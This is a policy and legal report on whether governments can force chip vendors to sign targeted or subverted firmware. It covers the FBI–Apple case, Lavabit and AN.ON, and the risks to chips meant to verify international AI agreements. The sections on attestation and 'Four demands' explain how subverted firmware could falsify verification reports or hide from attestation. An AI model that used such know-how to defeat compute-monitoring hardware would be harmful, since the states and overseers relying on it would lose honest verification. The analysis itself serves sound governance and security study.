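# Government orders that compel chip vendors to sign targeted firmware updates

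## How firmware signing works and what a government could demand

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip or device and controls its hardware. According to the US standards agency NIST, almost all electronic devices contain some, stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Makers of advanced chips commonly build them to run only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, a number that nobody can produce without the maker's secret signing key. This stops outsiders from loading their own code, but the vendor can still sign any firmware, and a government can give orders to a vendor that has staff and offices in its country. If a government orders the vendor to sign subverted firmware (compelled signing), the chip accepts it as genuine without anyone having to break the cryptography.

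Several governments have powers that might let them compel a chip vendor to sign a targeted firmware update. American courts can order companies to help carry out search warrants, and American agencies can serve secret demands on communications providers. British and Australian officials can require a company to build or maintain the ability to help them. Chinese law requires companies to support intelligence work and to report newly found software flaws to the state. In most cases, it is unsettled whether these powers extend to a chip vendor's signing key. The question matters beyond criminal investigations because several proposals for international agreements on AI would have chips report how their owners use them. Some states would then have to trust hardware from a rival's companies.

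### How a vendor signs firmware

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper that NIST staff wrote with the US National Security Agency, describes the usual workflow. Developers finish the code. One or more approvers examine it and submit it with their approval, and a signing system checks that the package meets the company's rules before signing it with a production key. That key is probably stored in a hardware security module, which Apple defines as a tamper-resistant computer that safeguards and manages digital keys. A single organisation typically controls the whole process, including the code on the device that checks the signature.

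The vendor signs a hash of the firmware image. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that works as a fingerprint: change the file slightly and the number comes out different. For NVIDIA's network cards, NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes a tool that computes a 256-bit hash of the image, encrypts it with a 2048-bit private key and attaches the result. Call the image M, the hash function H, the private-key operation D and the public-key operation E, which undoes D. The signature is then

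S = D(H(M)).

The device receives the firmware image M and its signature S. It computes the hash H(M), applies the public verification function E to S, and accepts the image only if the results match. E can be public because deriving the private signing function D from it is computationally infeasible.

All this depends on the device holding the right public key. Apple writes its public key into read-only memory during manufacture, where no later software can change it, according to *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply* (2016), an FBI engineer's statement in the bureau's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the company's BlueField network processors keep the public key outside the chip, and unchangeable code inside the chip compares it with a hash that NVIDIA has burned into fuses. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation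 Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a similar startup process for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips. A small security processor boots from fixed memory and verifies the next piece of firmware, which then verifies and loads the main control firmware.

Perino writes that only code the vendor has signed will run, as long as the cryptography holds and nobody can alter the embedded key. The check does not depend on why the vendor signed the code. Cooper and colleagues list threats that include key theft, intruders or insiders who add malicious code to the signing queue, honest mistakes and weak cryptography. To counter these, they recommend two approvers, isolated machines and a log of every use of the key. Their list does not include an order from the vendor's own government, and the precautions offer little protection against one because the approvers and log keepers all work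 for the company that must obey it.

### Aiming an update at chosen devices

A vendor can bind a signature to one device, as Apple's *Secure software updates* describes. Before installing an update, an iPhone sends Apple's server the hashes of the components it wants to install, a random one-time number and its ECID, a 64-bit identifier unique to its processor. The server checks that Apple currently permits those versions, then signs the hashes (H(M) in the notation above), the ECID and the random number together. At start-up, the phone checks that the signed ECID matches its own. This check fails if someone copies the package to another phone, and changing the ECID to match that phone would invalidate the signature.

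Perino cited this as a reassurance that software for one suspect's phone could not run on anyone else's. But the American Civil Liberties Union's guide for software developers, *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, warns that updates signed for a particular user make it easier to target that user with malware. Binding does protect bystanders, but it also makes targeting easier and makes an order look narrow and reasonable to whoever has to approve it.

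Chip vendors have some of the same machinery. In an ordinary update, an NVIDIA network card checks that the image suits its model and that the version is not on a forbidden list, but it does not check for an individual serial number. However, NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* describes a tool for test and support work that prepares a token for a specified device. A dedicated server signs the token before the operator applies it, and some tokens accompany debug firmware. A company with this process would find it hard to argue that it cannot sign something for a single device.

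A targeted update does not require a device-bound signature. As the ACLU points out, whoever controls the signing key can sign an ordinary image and send it only to the target, while all other customers keep receiving the clean version. The term "targeted update" covers both firmware signed to run only on chosen devices and firmware sent only to them. If an image without a device identifier leaks, it will run on every device of that model. Selective delivery also requires the vendor to tell its customers apart. Apple can do this because its devices must contact its servers for every update. It may be harder with AI chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that firmware for the control processor on NVIDIA's H100 typically comes bundled with the driver, so an operator could download the package anonymously and carry it into an isolated data centre.

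A vendor could also send everyone the same image with a dormant function. The ACLU guide gives the hypothetical example of a photo-sharing app whose maker must give all users a patch that lets the police switch on location tracking for particular people. This avoids having to deliver a separate image to each target, but it also gives a copy to any researcher who wants to examine it.

### Verification hardware and the state that relies on it

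Verification hardware means chips or devices that report whether a state is keeping an agreement, in this case one about AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a common design for such agreements, in which the parties set a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and verify all computing above it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that would sign certificates recording which code and data produced an AI model, and separate devices that would tap the network between chips or measure their power use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also lists on-chip mechanisms through which an international council could switch chips off if it cannot verify compliance. Much of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues doubt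 that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates protected processing areas on AI chips as still needing research before they could be used for governance.

The relying state is the one that must trust verification hardware made in a rival's jurisdiction. Suppose the United States and China agree on limits and both use chips from an American vendor. China would rely on the chips in American data centres to check whether America is complying, but the American government can order the vendor to sign subverted firmware, and a cooperative operator would install it. In Chinese data centres, where the chips are used to check China's compliance, subverted firmware could leak secrets, fabricate evidence of a violation or shut the machines down. The Chinese operator can decide when to install an update, though refusing updates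 leaves known flaws unpatched. Baker and colleagues describe untrusted designers and manufacturers as a severe problem for verification between these two countries, and add that a designer could abuse its "usual authority to sign firmware updates".

The usual way to check what firmware a remote device is running is attestation, in which the device sends a signed report of its firmware. Gu and colleagues traced the process on NVIDIA's H100. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key in its fuses and a certificate that links the key to NVIDIA. On request, the GPU returns a signed report of 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the certificates, uses an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the reported hashes with expected values from another NVIDIA service.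 NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company also both endorses its networking devices and supplies their reference values. Attestation therefore confirms only that the vendor has signed the firmware.

Attestation still makes a malicious update harder to hide. A subverted image has a different hash from the clean one, so the comparison fails unless the vendor also publishes the new hash as an expected value. A relying state that keeps its own copy of the list of expected values would see the new entry, but it could not easily tell sabotage from a bug fix, because most of the firmware is closed-source. Baker and colleagues add that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own properties. They expect attestation to catch the less sophisticated attempts.

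### Four demands

A government that wants control of a device can ask the vendor for four things, and the legal route it uses determines which of them it can compel.

A government can order the vendor's engineers to write the subverted code and sign it. The ACLU gives the example of a browser company ordered to build spyware into an update for one user. The tool then comes from the people who know the product best, which matters a lot with AI chips because outsiders have trouble working out their design. Gu and colleagues, a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct the H100's security design from patents and intercepted traffic, and still could not establish exactly which of its processors does what. This kind of order also leaves the most evidence, including the work in the version-control system, the approvals, the entry in the signing log, and the many employees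 who know about it.

If the government has written the code itself, it needs only the vendor's signature. In another of the ACLU's scenarios, the FBI orders a release manager at an operating-system project to distribute the FBI's own keystroke recorder and forbids him to discuss it. Fewer people learn of such an order, and the vendor may not understand what it is signing. The vendor's records would contain an approval and a signing event but no development history. Perino told the court that open-source code for bypassing the passcode limits already existed for older iPhones and would need only updating, but that no version of it could run without Apple's signature.

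Complying with either demand creates a signed image. Anyone who captures a copy can check that the vendor's key signed it, but cannot tell from the signature who gave the order. Attestation reports from some devices, including certain NVIDIA network products, contain the hash of the running firmware and show whether a debug token is active, so a relying state could notice if someone had used the debugging route.

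A government that obtains the signing key can sign any image for any device that trusts the key, as often as it likes, without going back to the company. The hardware security module makes the key hard to copy, so in practice the government might demand the module itself or standing access to it. Cooper and colleagues say that a thief who takes a signing key can sign arbitrary code, and that some systems have only limited means of revoking the key. A government with the key has the same power. They also advise against making the public key on a device permanent, because the platform then has no remedy if the matching private key is compromised. The handover might leave a record at the company, but later signatures made elsewhere would not, and the images would look exactly like the vendor's own. The government would, however, have to get them onto the devices without the vendor's help.

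A vendor can also give the government access without signing anything, by disclosing flaws it has not yet fixed and leaving the government to work out how to exploit them. This can be enough because, as Perino describes, the chain of trust is broken if any component can be made to load unsigned code. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. A flaw is less reliable than a signature, since it may not allow full control, may require access to the machine, and usually stops working once the vendor ships a patch. However, updates cannot fix flaws in the fixed start-up memory. Disclosure also leaves little trace, because a vulnerability report to a government agency looks like routine security work, and an attack that takes hold after the device has measured its firmware can leave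 the reported hashes unchanged.

Most of these traces are inside the vendor, where a foreign government cannot inspect them. A state that relies on the chips can examine only what it receives, chiefly the firmware image and the attestation report. Proposals such as transparency logs (public records of every signed version) and co-signing (a requirement that several independent parties sign) therefore focus on the image.

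### Questions for each legal route

The laws and disputes in the following sections come from different fields, and few of them concern chips. Seven questions make them comparable.

1. Who can be ordered? A law written for telephone or internet companies may not cover a chip designer, and some powers reach individual employees as well as firms.
2. What can the government demand? A power to obtain existing information might cover a list of flaws, and possibly a key, without covering the writing of new code.
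3. Who decides? It may be a judge, a minister or the agency that wants the help, and the review may come before the order or only after a complaint.
4. How secret is it? Many orders come with a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that the order exists or what it says. Under American gag orders, the ACLU notes, the recipient may still consult a lawyer.
5. Can the vendor refuse? This covers the right to challenge an order, the grounds that count, and the penalty for ignoring it. A right to appeal is worth less to a small firm that cannot pay for one.
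6. Does it reach devices abroad? Jurisdiction over the company may be enough, or the law may require a link to a domestic investigation. For a relying state this can settle the matter.
7. What does the record show? Some powers have a history of published rulings and others have almost none. Where gag orders are routine, the absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has used the power.

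## The FBI's 2016 order against Apple

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open a locked iPhone, and suggested that Apple write and sign special software to do so. Few American disputes over compelled signing have as full a public record, because both sides argued at length in public filings about whether a court can make a company use its signing key against its own product. No court settled the question, because the FBI found another way into the phone before the hearing.

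### What the court ordered

Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015, had used the phone for work. The FBI had a warrant to search it, and the county health department, which owned it, agreed to the search. But the US Department of Justice explained in the *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) that anyone guessing the passcode had to type each attempt by hand and wait up to an hour after the ninth wrong one, and that a tenth might permanently erase the keys to the data. Perino, the FBI engineer, estimated that without these safeguards, trying all 10,000 possible four-digit codes electronically would take less than a day.

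The guessing had to happen on the phone itself, because the key to its data combines the passcode with a secret number fused into the processor. According to Perino, the FBI had managed this without Apple on the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4, where a flaw in the read-only start-up code let the FBI and the forensics company Cellebrite load a small unsigned operating system into memory and run a guessing program from there. Apple closed the flaw with the iPhone 4S in 2011. Similar guessing software still worked on an iPhone 6 Plus whose protections the FBI's testers had already broken. To run on Farook's phone, it would have needed Apple's signature and further work to avoid the delays and the erasure.

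Judge Sheri Pym signed the order on the day the government applied, without hearing from Apple. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required "reasonable technical assistance" that would do three things:

1. bypass or disable the auto-erase function, whether or not Farook had switched it on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's physical port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or another available protocol;
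3. ensure that the phone's software added no deliberate delay between attempts, beyond what the hardware itself imposed.

Under the order, Apple could do this by giving the FBI a signed software file that would load and run from the phone's working memory, without changing the installed operating system or the user's data. Apple would code the file with a unique identifier of the phone so that it "would only load and execute" on that phone. The FBI could load the file at a government facility, or Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let agents enter passcode guesses remotely. Apple could use another method if the government agreed, and had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

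The order demanded a targeted update in the strictest sense, requiring Apple to write and sign the code but letting it keep the key. The order did not forbid Apple to talk about it, and Apple promptly published a statement opposing it. Three days after the order, the US Department of Justice filed the *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), asking the judge to enforce it.

### Could the software run on another phone?

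Perino swore that it could not. He relied on Apple's device-bound signing and suggested a second safeguard, in which the software would read the identifier of the phone it was running on and quit if it did not match.

In a reply brief of 15 March, Apple (2016) quoted its engineer Erik Neuenschwander, who called Perino's account of the process inaccurate. He explained that Apple builds one operating system for each phone model, not for each phone, and adds a personalised signature during installation. Once the weakened system existed, Apple or an attacker with enough access could probably adapt it to another phone of the same model in "only minutes".

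Both engineers can be right. Perino described what a thief could do with the finished file, which is very little without Apple's key, while Neuenschwander described what Apple, or anyone able to make Apple's systems sign, could do. A judge worried about stolen software has some reason to find Perino reassuring. But a relying state worries about the vendor acting under orders, and the identifier doesn't protect against that because the vendor can sign again with a different one.

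In its brief of 10 March, the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the US Department of Justice argued that the code need never leave Apple and that Apple had shown it could guard its secrets. Apple answered that the code would be used many times and that each use would add to the risk of theft. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases. The order restricted the file to one phone, but it could not limit how many further orders the government might seek once Apple had done the difficult work of writing the code.

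### The All Writs Act and the *New York Telephone* factors

No statute required Apple to do any of this, so the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. The act lets federal courts issue writs (formal orders) that are "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" and consistent with "the usages and principles of law". A court may use this power only to fill gaps that other statutes leave, and only in support of something it already has authority to do. In this case, the court already had authority to have the phone searched under a warrant.

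The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1977. The FBI was investigating a gambling operation and had court permission to use a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone. It could not install one without alerting the suspects unless the telephone company leased it a line. The Court upheld an order requiring the company to help. It considered three factors, all of which Apple and the government disputed in Apple's case: how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposed, and how necessary the company's help was.

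**Closeness.** Apple had designed and sold the phone, licensed its software to the user, and made the phone run only code that Apple had signed. The government argued in its February motion that Apple had thereby made itself essential to any search. The US Department of Justice added in March that Apple's servers had been in contact with the phone as late as October 2015. Apple replied that it did not own or hold the phone, had no existing way to reach the data, and had no connection with a crime that was already over. The gamblers in *New York Telephone*, by contrast, were still using the company's lines. Apple also pointed out that no court had treated a software licence as a sufficient link.

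A chip vendor would be in roughly the same position as Apple. It sells the hardware outright but keeps the firmware closed and holds the only signing key the chip accepts. Under the government's theory, that control brings a company within reach of the All Writs Act, so the design that keeps outsiders from altering the firmware also makes it easier for the government to compel the vendor's help.

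*Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (MacRumors, 2016) reports Apple's estimate that six to ten engineers would spend a substantial part of their time for two to four weeks complying with the order. The work would include new code, documentation, quality testing and a log of the whole process. If many such demands followed, Apple would need a permanent department for them. The US Department of Justice compared Apple's staffing estimate with its workforce of 100,000 and offered to pay reasonable costs.

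The harder dispute was over whether a court can order a company to create something new. The government relied on *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 federal appeals court decision that is binding on federal courts in California. The court upheld an order requiring a telephone company, over its objections, to program twelve computers to trace incoming calls. Another appeals court had upheld a similar order a year earlier. Apple checked the records of both cases and found that the "programming" meant a technician typing at a teletypewriter in one and less than a minute's work in the other. More importantly, both companies already had the tracing function and used it themselves. The government replied that developing those programs must have taken longer. That is surely true, but the companies had developed them for their own purposes, not under a court order.

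Apple had the stronger argument on the precedents, because none of the cases required a company to build a tool it did not have and did not want. But that distinction is weaker for a vendor that already makes debug firmware and signs tokens for individual devices, as NVIDIA does for some of its network products. An order to use that process again would be much like the one in *Mountain Bell*.

Apple also counted the harm to its customers' security and the prospect of endless further orders as part of the burden. It cited *Plum Creek*, a 1979 case in which the same appeals court refused to make a sawmill's staff wear monitoring equipment, partly because of the safety risks and costs to the company. The government argued that *Plum Creek* was different because the devices could have caught in machinery, the company was itself under investigation, and the devices merely saved the inspectors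 time. The government had the stronger precedent on future orders, because the Supreme Court in 1977 had weighed only the order before it, even though it knew the telephone company would face more. However, installing many pen registers does not make the next one more dangerous for a telephone company's other customers.

Apple warned that other governments would ask for whatever the United States obtained. The U.S. government replied that such pressure came from Apple's choice to do business abroad, and noted that China had asked for information on over 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015 and received data 74% of the time. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, swore in a statement that Apple had never given any government its operating system's source code and that, as he understood it, Apple had never worked with one to create a backdoor. His statement was filed with a declaration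 by one of Apple's lawyers, the *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna* (2016).

**Necessity.** According to the February motion, technicians from Apple and the FBI had together failed to find any other workable method. Apple objected that the government had not shown that it had asked its other agencies for help. It quoted Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, who said every expert he knew believed the National Security Agency could open the phone. Apple also blamed the FBI for a reset of the phone's cloud password soon after the attack. The reset, which Comey had called a mistake, ruled out a fresh backup. Perino disputed that this had made a difference. He had tested similar phones in a radio-shielded chamber and found that after a restart they did not switch on their Wi-Fi until someone entered the passcode. Agents had found Farook's phone switched off, so it would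 not have backed itself up even without the reset.

The parties also disagreed about the legal standard. Apple read *New York Telephone* to mean that there must be "no conceivable way" to proceed without the company. The government argued that this was too strict, since the Act covers orders that are "necessary or appropriate", and that it met the stricter test anyway because the FBI could not unlock the phone without Apple. It filed that brief on 10 March, and on 28 March it told the court that it had got into the phone.

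### Congress's silence and compelled speech

Apple argued more broadly that the decision belonged to Congress and that Congress had already made it. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build networks that the police can tap. But it does not let law enforcement agencies dictate specific designs, it exempts "information services", and it excuses carriers from decrypting a customer's messages unless they supplied the encryption and have the information needed to decrypt them. Apple argued that if Congress had spared even carriers this duty, a court could not impose it on a company that was not a carrier. Officials had since drafted a broader law but dropped it when they saw that Congress would not pass it.

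The US Department of Justice replied that CALEA concerns the live interception of communications on carriers' networks, not data stored on a seized phone. The clause about designs restricts what agencies may do under CALEA itself and does not mention the courts. As for the abandoned proposal, the Supreme Court had held in *FTC v. Dean Foods* (1966) that a failed bill does not take away a power that courts already have under the All Writs Act. Apple cited other cases in which the Supreme Court had given weight to long and deliberate inaction by Congress. The text of CALEA seems to favour the government, since nothing in it directly covers a locked handset. But if courts could use the All Writs Act to fill every gap in a detailed statute, the Act would give them very broad power.

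A chip vendor would have a weaker version of this defence. Apple's case rested partly on its messaging services, which brought it within CALEA's exemptions. A company that only sells processors could not make that argument, and would have to rely on the general point that Congress had considered wider duties and declined to impose them.

Apple argued that the order was unconstitutional because software is speech. Its engineers choose how to write code much as authors choose words, it said, so an order to write code against the company's convictions would compel it to speak. Apple made the same argument about the signature, describing signing as "endorsing code that it deems dangerous". The government answered that the order regulated what the software did and left Apple free to express anything in the code's names and comments. It relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme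 Court held that law schools do not endorse the army's policies by admitting its recruiters. Both sides quoted a 2001 appeals decision, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Apple used it to argue that code conveying information is speech, while the government cited its remark that what code does when it runs is not speech.

On endorsement, the government replied that nobody would take the code for Apple's own view, because people would know that the law had required Apple to write it. That was plausible in such a widely discussed case. It would be much less plausible under a gag order, when customers cannot tell a compelled signature from a voluntary one. No judge ruled on Apple's speech claim, so it is unknown whether a judge would give weight to that difference.

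### The contrary ruling in Brooklyn

On 29 February 2016, during the California dispute, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request involving an iPhone from a drug investigation. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc* shows that the government applied on 8 October 2015, almost two months before the San Bernardino attack. The government probably expected no trouble, since Apple had for years obeyed such orders for older phones. Many of those orders were unpublished, and Apple later acknowledged that no judge had questioned them before. Orenstein raised the doubt himself and asked Apple for its views.

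He concluded that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if it gives the government a power that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. Otherwise the executive could get from a judge, often in a sealed proceeding, what it had failed to get from the legislature. He added that even if the Act did apply, he would refuse under the *New York Telephone* factors.

The facts were easier for the government than those in California. The Brooklyn phone ran an older operating system, from which Apple could extract data with an existing method, so nobody needed to build a weakened system. But the government's need was smaller, because the case concerned drugs rather than a mass killing and the defendant had already pleaded guilty. Orenstein's main reasoning does not depend on these differences, because if the Act gives courts no power to order help with an existing tool,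 it can hardly let them order the creation of a new one.

The US Department of Justice argued in its March brief that Orenstein had not dealt with *Dean Foods* or *Mountain Bell*, and that he had revived a dissenting judge's argument that the Supreme Court rejected in *New York Telephone*, a 1977 case about pen registers. The objection has some force, since the majority in that case upheld an order that no statute specifically authorised. The government asked a district judge to review Orenstein's decision, and Apple (2016) filed its opposition in April. A week later the government withdrew its request because someone had supplied the passcode. Two magistrate judges had reached opposite results within two weeks of each other, and neither decision binds any other court.

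### Footnote 9 and the Lavabit case

The order left Apple in control of its signing key, but the US Department of Justice, in footnote 9 of its March brief, raised the possibility of taking it. The department wrote that the FBI could not alter the phone's software itself without the source code and Apple's "private electronic signature". The government had not asked for these because it thought Apple would find such a request "less palatable". The department added that handing them over, if Apple preferred, might mean less work for Apple's programmers. Apple took this as a threat and warned of "catastrophic security implications".

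The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the brief. Two pages later the government called the source code and the signature "the keys to the kingdom", and used Apple's record of protecting them to argue that Apple could protect the new software too. To show that it needed Apple's help, the government later quoted Neuenschwander's view that outsiders would not know enough about Apple's software to do the job, and concluded that the keys and source code might not be enough. Perino's declaration cited Apple's advice to developers that a signing identity is "completely compromised" once it leaves the physical control of those authorised to use it. The footnote reads more like a bargaining move than a plan, but in it the US government publicly stated that a court might be able to order a company to surrender its signing key.

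The footnote cited as authority a 2014 appeals decision about Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013 the FBI had a court order to record information about the communications of one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Because Lavabit encrypted its traffic, the government demanded the private key that protected it. The owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, and at one point handed over the key printed in type too small to read. After the court imposed fines for contempt, he supplied a usable copy and closed the company.

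Lavabit is weaker support than the citation suggests. The appeals court upheld the fines because the company had not properly raised its main objections in the lower court, so the appeals court never decided whether the law allowed the government to demand the key. The key also served a different purpose, securing the connection between Lavabit's servers and its users. Whoever held it could read users' traffic or pose as the service, but could not use it to make a device accept new software. The case still showed that an American court will punish a company for withholding a key, and that a demand aimed at one customer can expose all of them.

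There may also be a practical obstacle to handing over the signing key. Julian Sanchez, who wrote about surveillance law at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the key may be stored in a hardware module from which it cannot be extracted. If the government took the module instead, a vendor without a backup could no longer update its own products. An order to sign a particular file is easier to obey and easier to defend before a judge.

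### How the case ended

Judge Pym had set a hearing for 22 March. The day before, the government asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. On 28 March the government reported that it had accessed the phone. The US District Court for the Central District of California then vacated its order against Apple in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016), which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse dates to 29 March. A vacated order has no legal force and sets no precedent for either the government's reading of the Act or Apple's.

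The Justice Department's inspector general later examined whether the FBI had told Congress and the court the truth about its ability to open the phone. In a March 2018 report, he found no evidence that the FBI could already open it when officials said it could not. But he also found that the FBI had not searched thoroughly for a way to open it before going to court. The unit in charge of the problem, where Perino was technical director, had not asked everyone who might help. The head of another FBI unit began asking outside companies only shortly before the government applied for the order, and one company he knew well was already about 90% of the way to a solution. According to the report, the chief of Perino's unit was unhappy when that solution ended the case against Apple.

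These findings bear on necessity because a judge who decides such an application quickly, after hearing only from the government, has to rely on what the investigators say they have tried. In this case the investigators were honest but wrong, and the error came to light because Apple had the money and the will to delay the process for six weeks. A smaller vendor might well have complied within the five days.

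No appellate court appears to have decided since then whether the All Writs Act can compel a company to write and sign new software. Perhaps the nearest later dispute was in 2018, when Facebook reportedly persuaded a federal judge in Fresno not to hold it in contempt for refusing to enable wiretapping of its Messenger calls. That dispute arose under different surveillance law, and the ruling is sealed. Other orders under the All Writs Act may also be sealed, so the lack of published decisions does not mean the government has stopped seeking orders to write and sign software.

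### Verification hardware installed abroad

The All Writs Act would be a poor way to make an American company sign an update for its verification chips in a rival state's data centres. As the US Department of Justice stressed, a court can use the Act only in aid of jurisdiction it already has, which in San Bernardino came from a search warrant. Federal magistrate judges can generally issue warrants only for property in their own districts, with a few exceptions for places such as American diplomatic premises. A rule change in December 2016 allows remote searches of computers when someone has used technology to hide the computers' location, but a data centre declared under a treaty has a known address. Without a valid warrant, the court would have no jurisdiction for an All Writs order to aid.

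Possession of the device also matters. The government argued that Apple's fears were exaggerated because the FBI "first had to recover" the phone before the software could be of any use. In a foreign data centre, the local operator has the machines and decides what to install. Chips still in an American warehouse awaiting export are more exposed, because a US court has jurisdiction over both the hardware and the vendor. The file described in the order would also have run only from working memory and disappeared when the phone lost power. That is enough for a single search, but falsifying a chip's reports for months would require firmware that stays in place or loads again at every start.

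A US warrant can, however, reach chips in American data centres, which the rival relies on to check American compliance. But a warrant authorises a search for evidence of a crime, and it is hard to see how ordering a vendor to deceive a treaty partner would aid such a search. The government would also have to ask a judge for the order, and the vendor could contest it, perhaps in public. An administration that wanted to cheat on an agreement would therefore have little reason to go through the courts.

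The larger risk is what could remain after a lawful domestic case. Investigators might seize a server in a fraud or smuggling case and obtain an order for firmware that opens its chips. The judge could limit that file to the seized machine, as Pym did, but the vendor would still have working code and experienced engineers. If Neuenschwander's estimate held for chips, adapting the code to another unit of the same model would take minutes. Any further use would need other legal authority or the vendor's consent, and a way to get the file onto the target. Footnote 9 points to a worse risk for a relying state, since firmware signed in Virginia would pass the signature check in Shanghai because a signing key has no territorial limit.

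## Court-ordered software changes that companies carried out

Apple never had to write the software the FBI wanted, but three other cases give some idea of what happens when a company obeys an order to change its software. They involved a German anonymity service in 2003, an American in-car assistance system whose appeal ended the same year, and a German email provider around 2020. All three companies had to comply before a higher court had ruled on their appeals.

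### The German anonymity service JAP

AN.ON was a publicly funded research project that let people browse the web anonymously. Its partners were Dresden University of Technology, the Free University of Berlin and the ULD, the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. Users installed a program called JAP (Java Anonymous Proxy), which sent their encrypted traffic through a chain of servers called mixes. Each mix repackaged the traffic so that no single operator could match a user to a website. But the Dresden university ran every mix in the chain that most people used.

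In June 2003, police investigating a child pornography case asked the anonymity service AN.ON to identify a past user, which it could not do because it kept no logs. Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski (2003) describe what followed in *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"*. An officer asked whether the project could identify future visitors to a particular web address, and staff replied that it could if a judge ordered it. The partners then agreed to cooperate in individual cases and added a logging function to the mix software. Germany's federal police took over the case, telephoned the project on 30 June and faxed it an order from the local court in Frankfurt four days later. Florian Weimer, who discussed the code on a security mailing list in *Re: Popular Net anonymity service back-doored* (2003), dated the change to 27 June, about a week before the court order.

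The last mix in the chain handles each request unencrypted. Weimer explained that when this mix detected a visit to a listed address, it logged the request with an ID number and passed the number back through the chain. The first mix then logged the same number alongside the user's IP address. Dresden held both logs, which together could identify the visitor.

The court order, read literally, covered all JAP users, because it named an address through which they all reached the web. The address the police wanted to watch appeared only in their cover letter. The partners followed the cover letter, and Bäumler and colleagues say the logging affected no other websites or users. But Weimer noticed that the code matched web addresses by pattern, so a very short pattern would have made it log every request. The operator could easily change the limit to one target, as with the phone identifier in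 Apple's case.

The logging function ran on the servers and did not reach users in an update, although many people thought at the time that it had. Greene (2003), in *Popular Net anonymity service back-doored*, reported that the project had taken the service down, blamed a hardware failure, and then made everyone install a version containing the back door. Weimer says, as do Bäumler and colleagues, that the compulsory update had nothing to do with the logging. Weimer argues convincingly that if the function had been in the users' own program, they could have avoided it by using a different one.

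The change to JAP became public because the project published its source code. According to Greene, a reader found lines such as "Loading Crime Detection Data" and posted them to an internet discussion group, where the JAP team admitted what they were. The ULD issued its first press release on 19 August, more than seven weeks after the code was added. The partners had kept quiet because German law generally forbids disclosing details of a continuing investigation. Bäumler and colleagues later called this silence a mistake.

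The ULD had appealed at once, but the order stayed in force until the regional court suspended it on 11 July. Because of a mistake at the court, the ULD learned of the suspension only on 26 August. By then the function had logged a single visit, made after the suspension. The project switched the logging off and intended to withhold the record until the court reached a final decision. Before it did, the federal police obtained a search order from the local court and went to the home of the Dresden institute's director on a Saturday, and the project gave them the record under protest. The regional court cancelled the original order in September, after the police had obtained the record. In November it also ruled the search unlawful, according to the ULD's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2004* (2004).

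The regional court's reason was that the local court had used a provision for obtaining connection data that a provider already holds, and AN.ON held none. A separate provision allowed surveillance of future communications in cases of listed serious crimes. The partners accepted that they would have to obey an order made under that provision, and they kept the function in the software. AN.ON's *JAP and Crime Prevention* reports one surveillance order in 2006, which covered a few web addresses for a month, and explains that the function works only if every mix operator in a chain cooperates.

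### A car's emergency system used as a microphone

The Register (2003) reported that FBI agents in Las Vegas obtained a court order in 2001 requiring the American company to activate a listening feature in a customer's car and pass the sound to the FBI. The company's system connected drivers to call centres for navigation, roadside help and emergencies. If a customer reported a car stolen, the company could send a signal that made the car silently telephone an operator, who could hear everything said inside. The company did not have to write any software for the FBI, because the system already had this function.

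The FBI used the federal wiretap law known as Title III, which requires communications providers, landlords, custodians and any "other person" to give the technical help needed for an interception. A judge issued a series of thirty-day orders for one vehicle without first hearing from the company. The company obeyed the first order but refused the second. The judge declined the government's request to hold the company in contempt but told it to comply. It then obeyed the second order and the later ones while appealing. In November 2003, a federal appeals court ruled in the company's favour by two votes to one. All the orders had expired by then, but the court decided the case anyway because thirty days is too short for an appeal and the government expected to make similar requests.

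Judge Marsha Berzon wrote the majority opinion in *In re Application of the United States* (2003), usually known as *The Company v. United States*. She accepted most of the government's argument. She agreed that the company counted as a communications provider and also as an "other person", which she defined as someone who provides a service to the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception. She did not object to eavesdropping through a safety device, as long as a court had authorised it.

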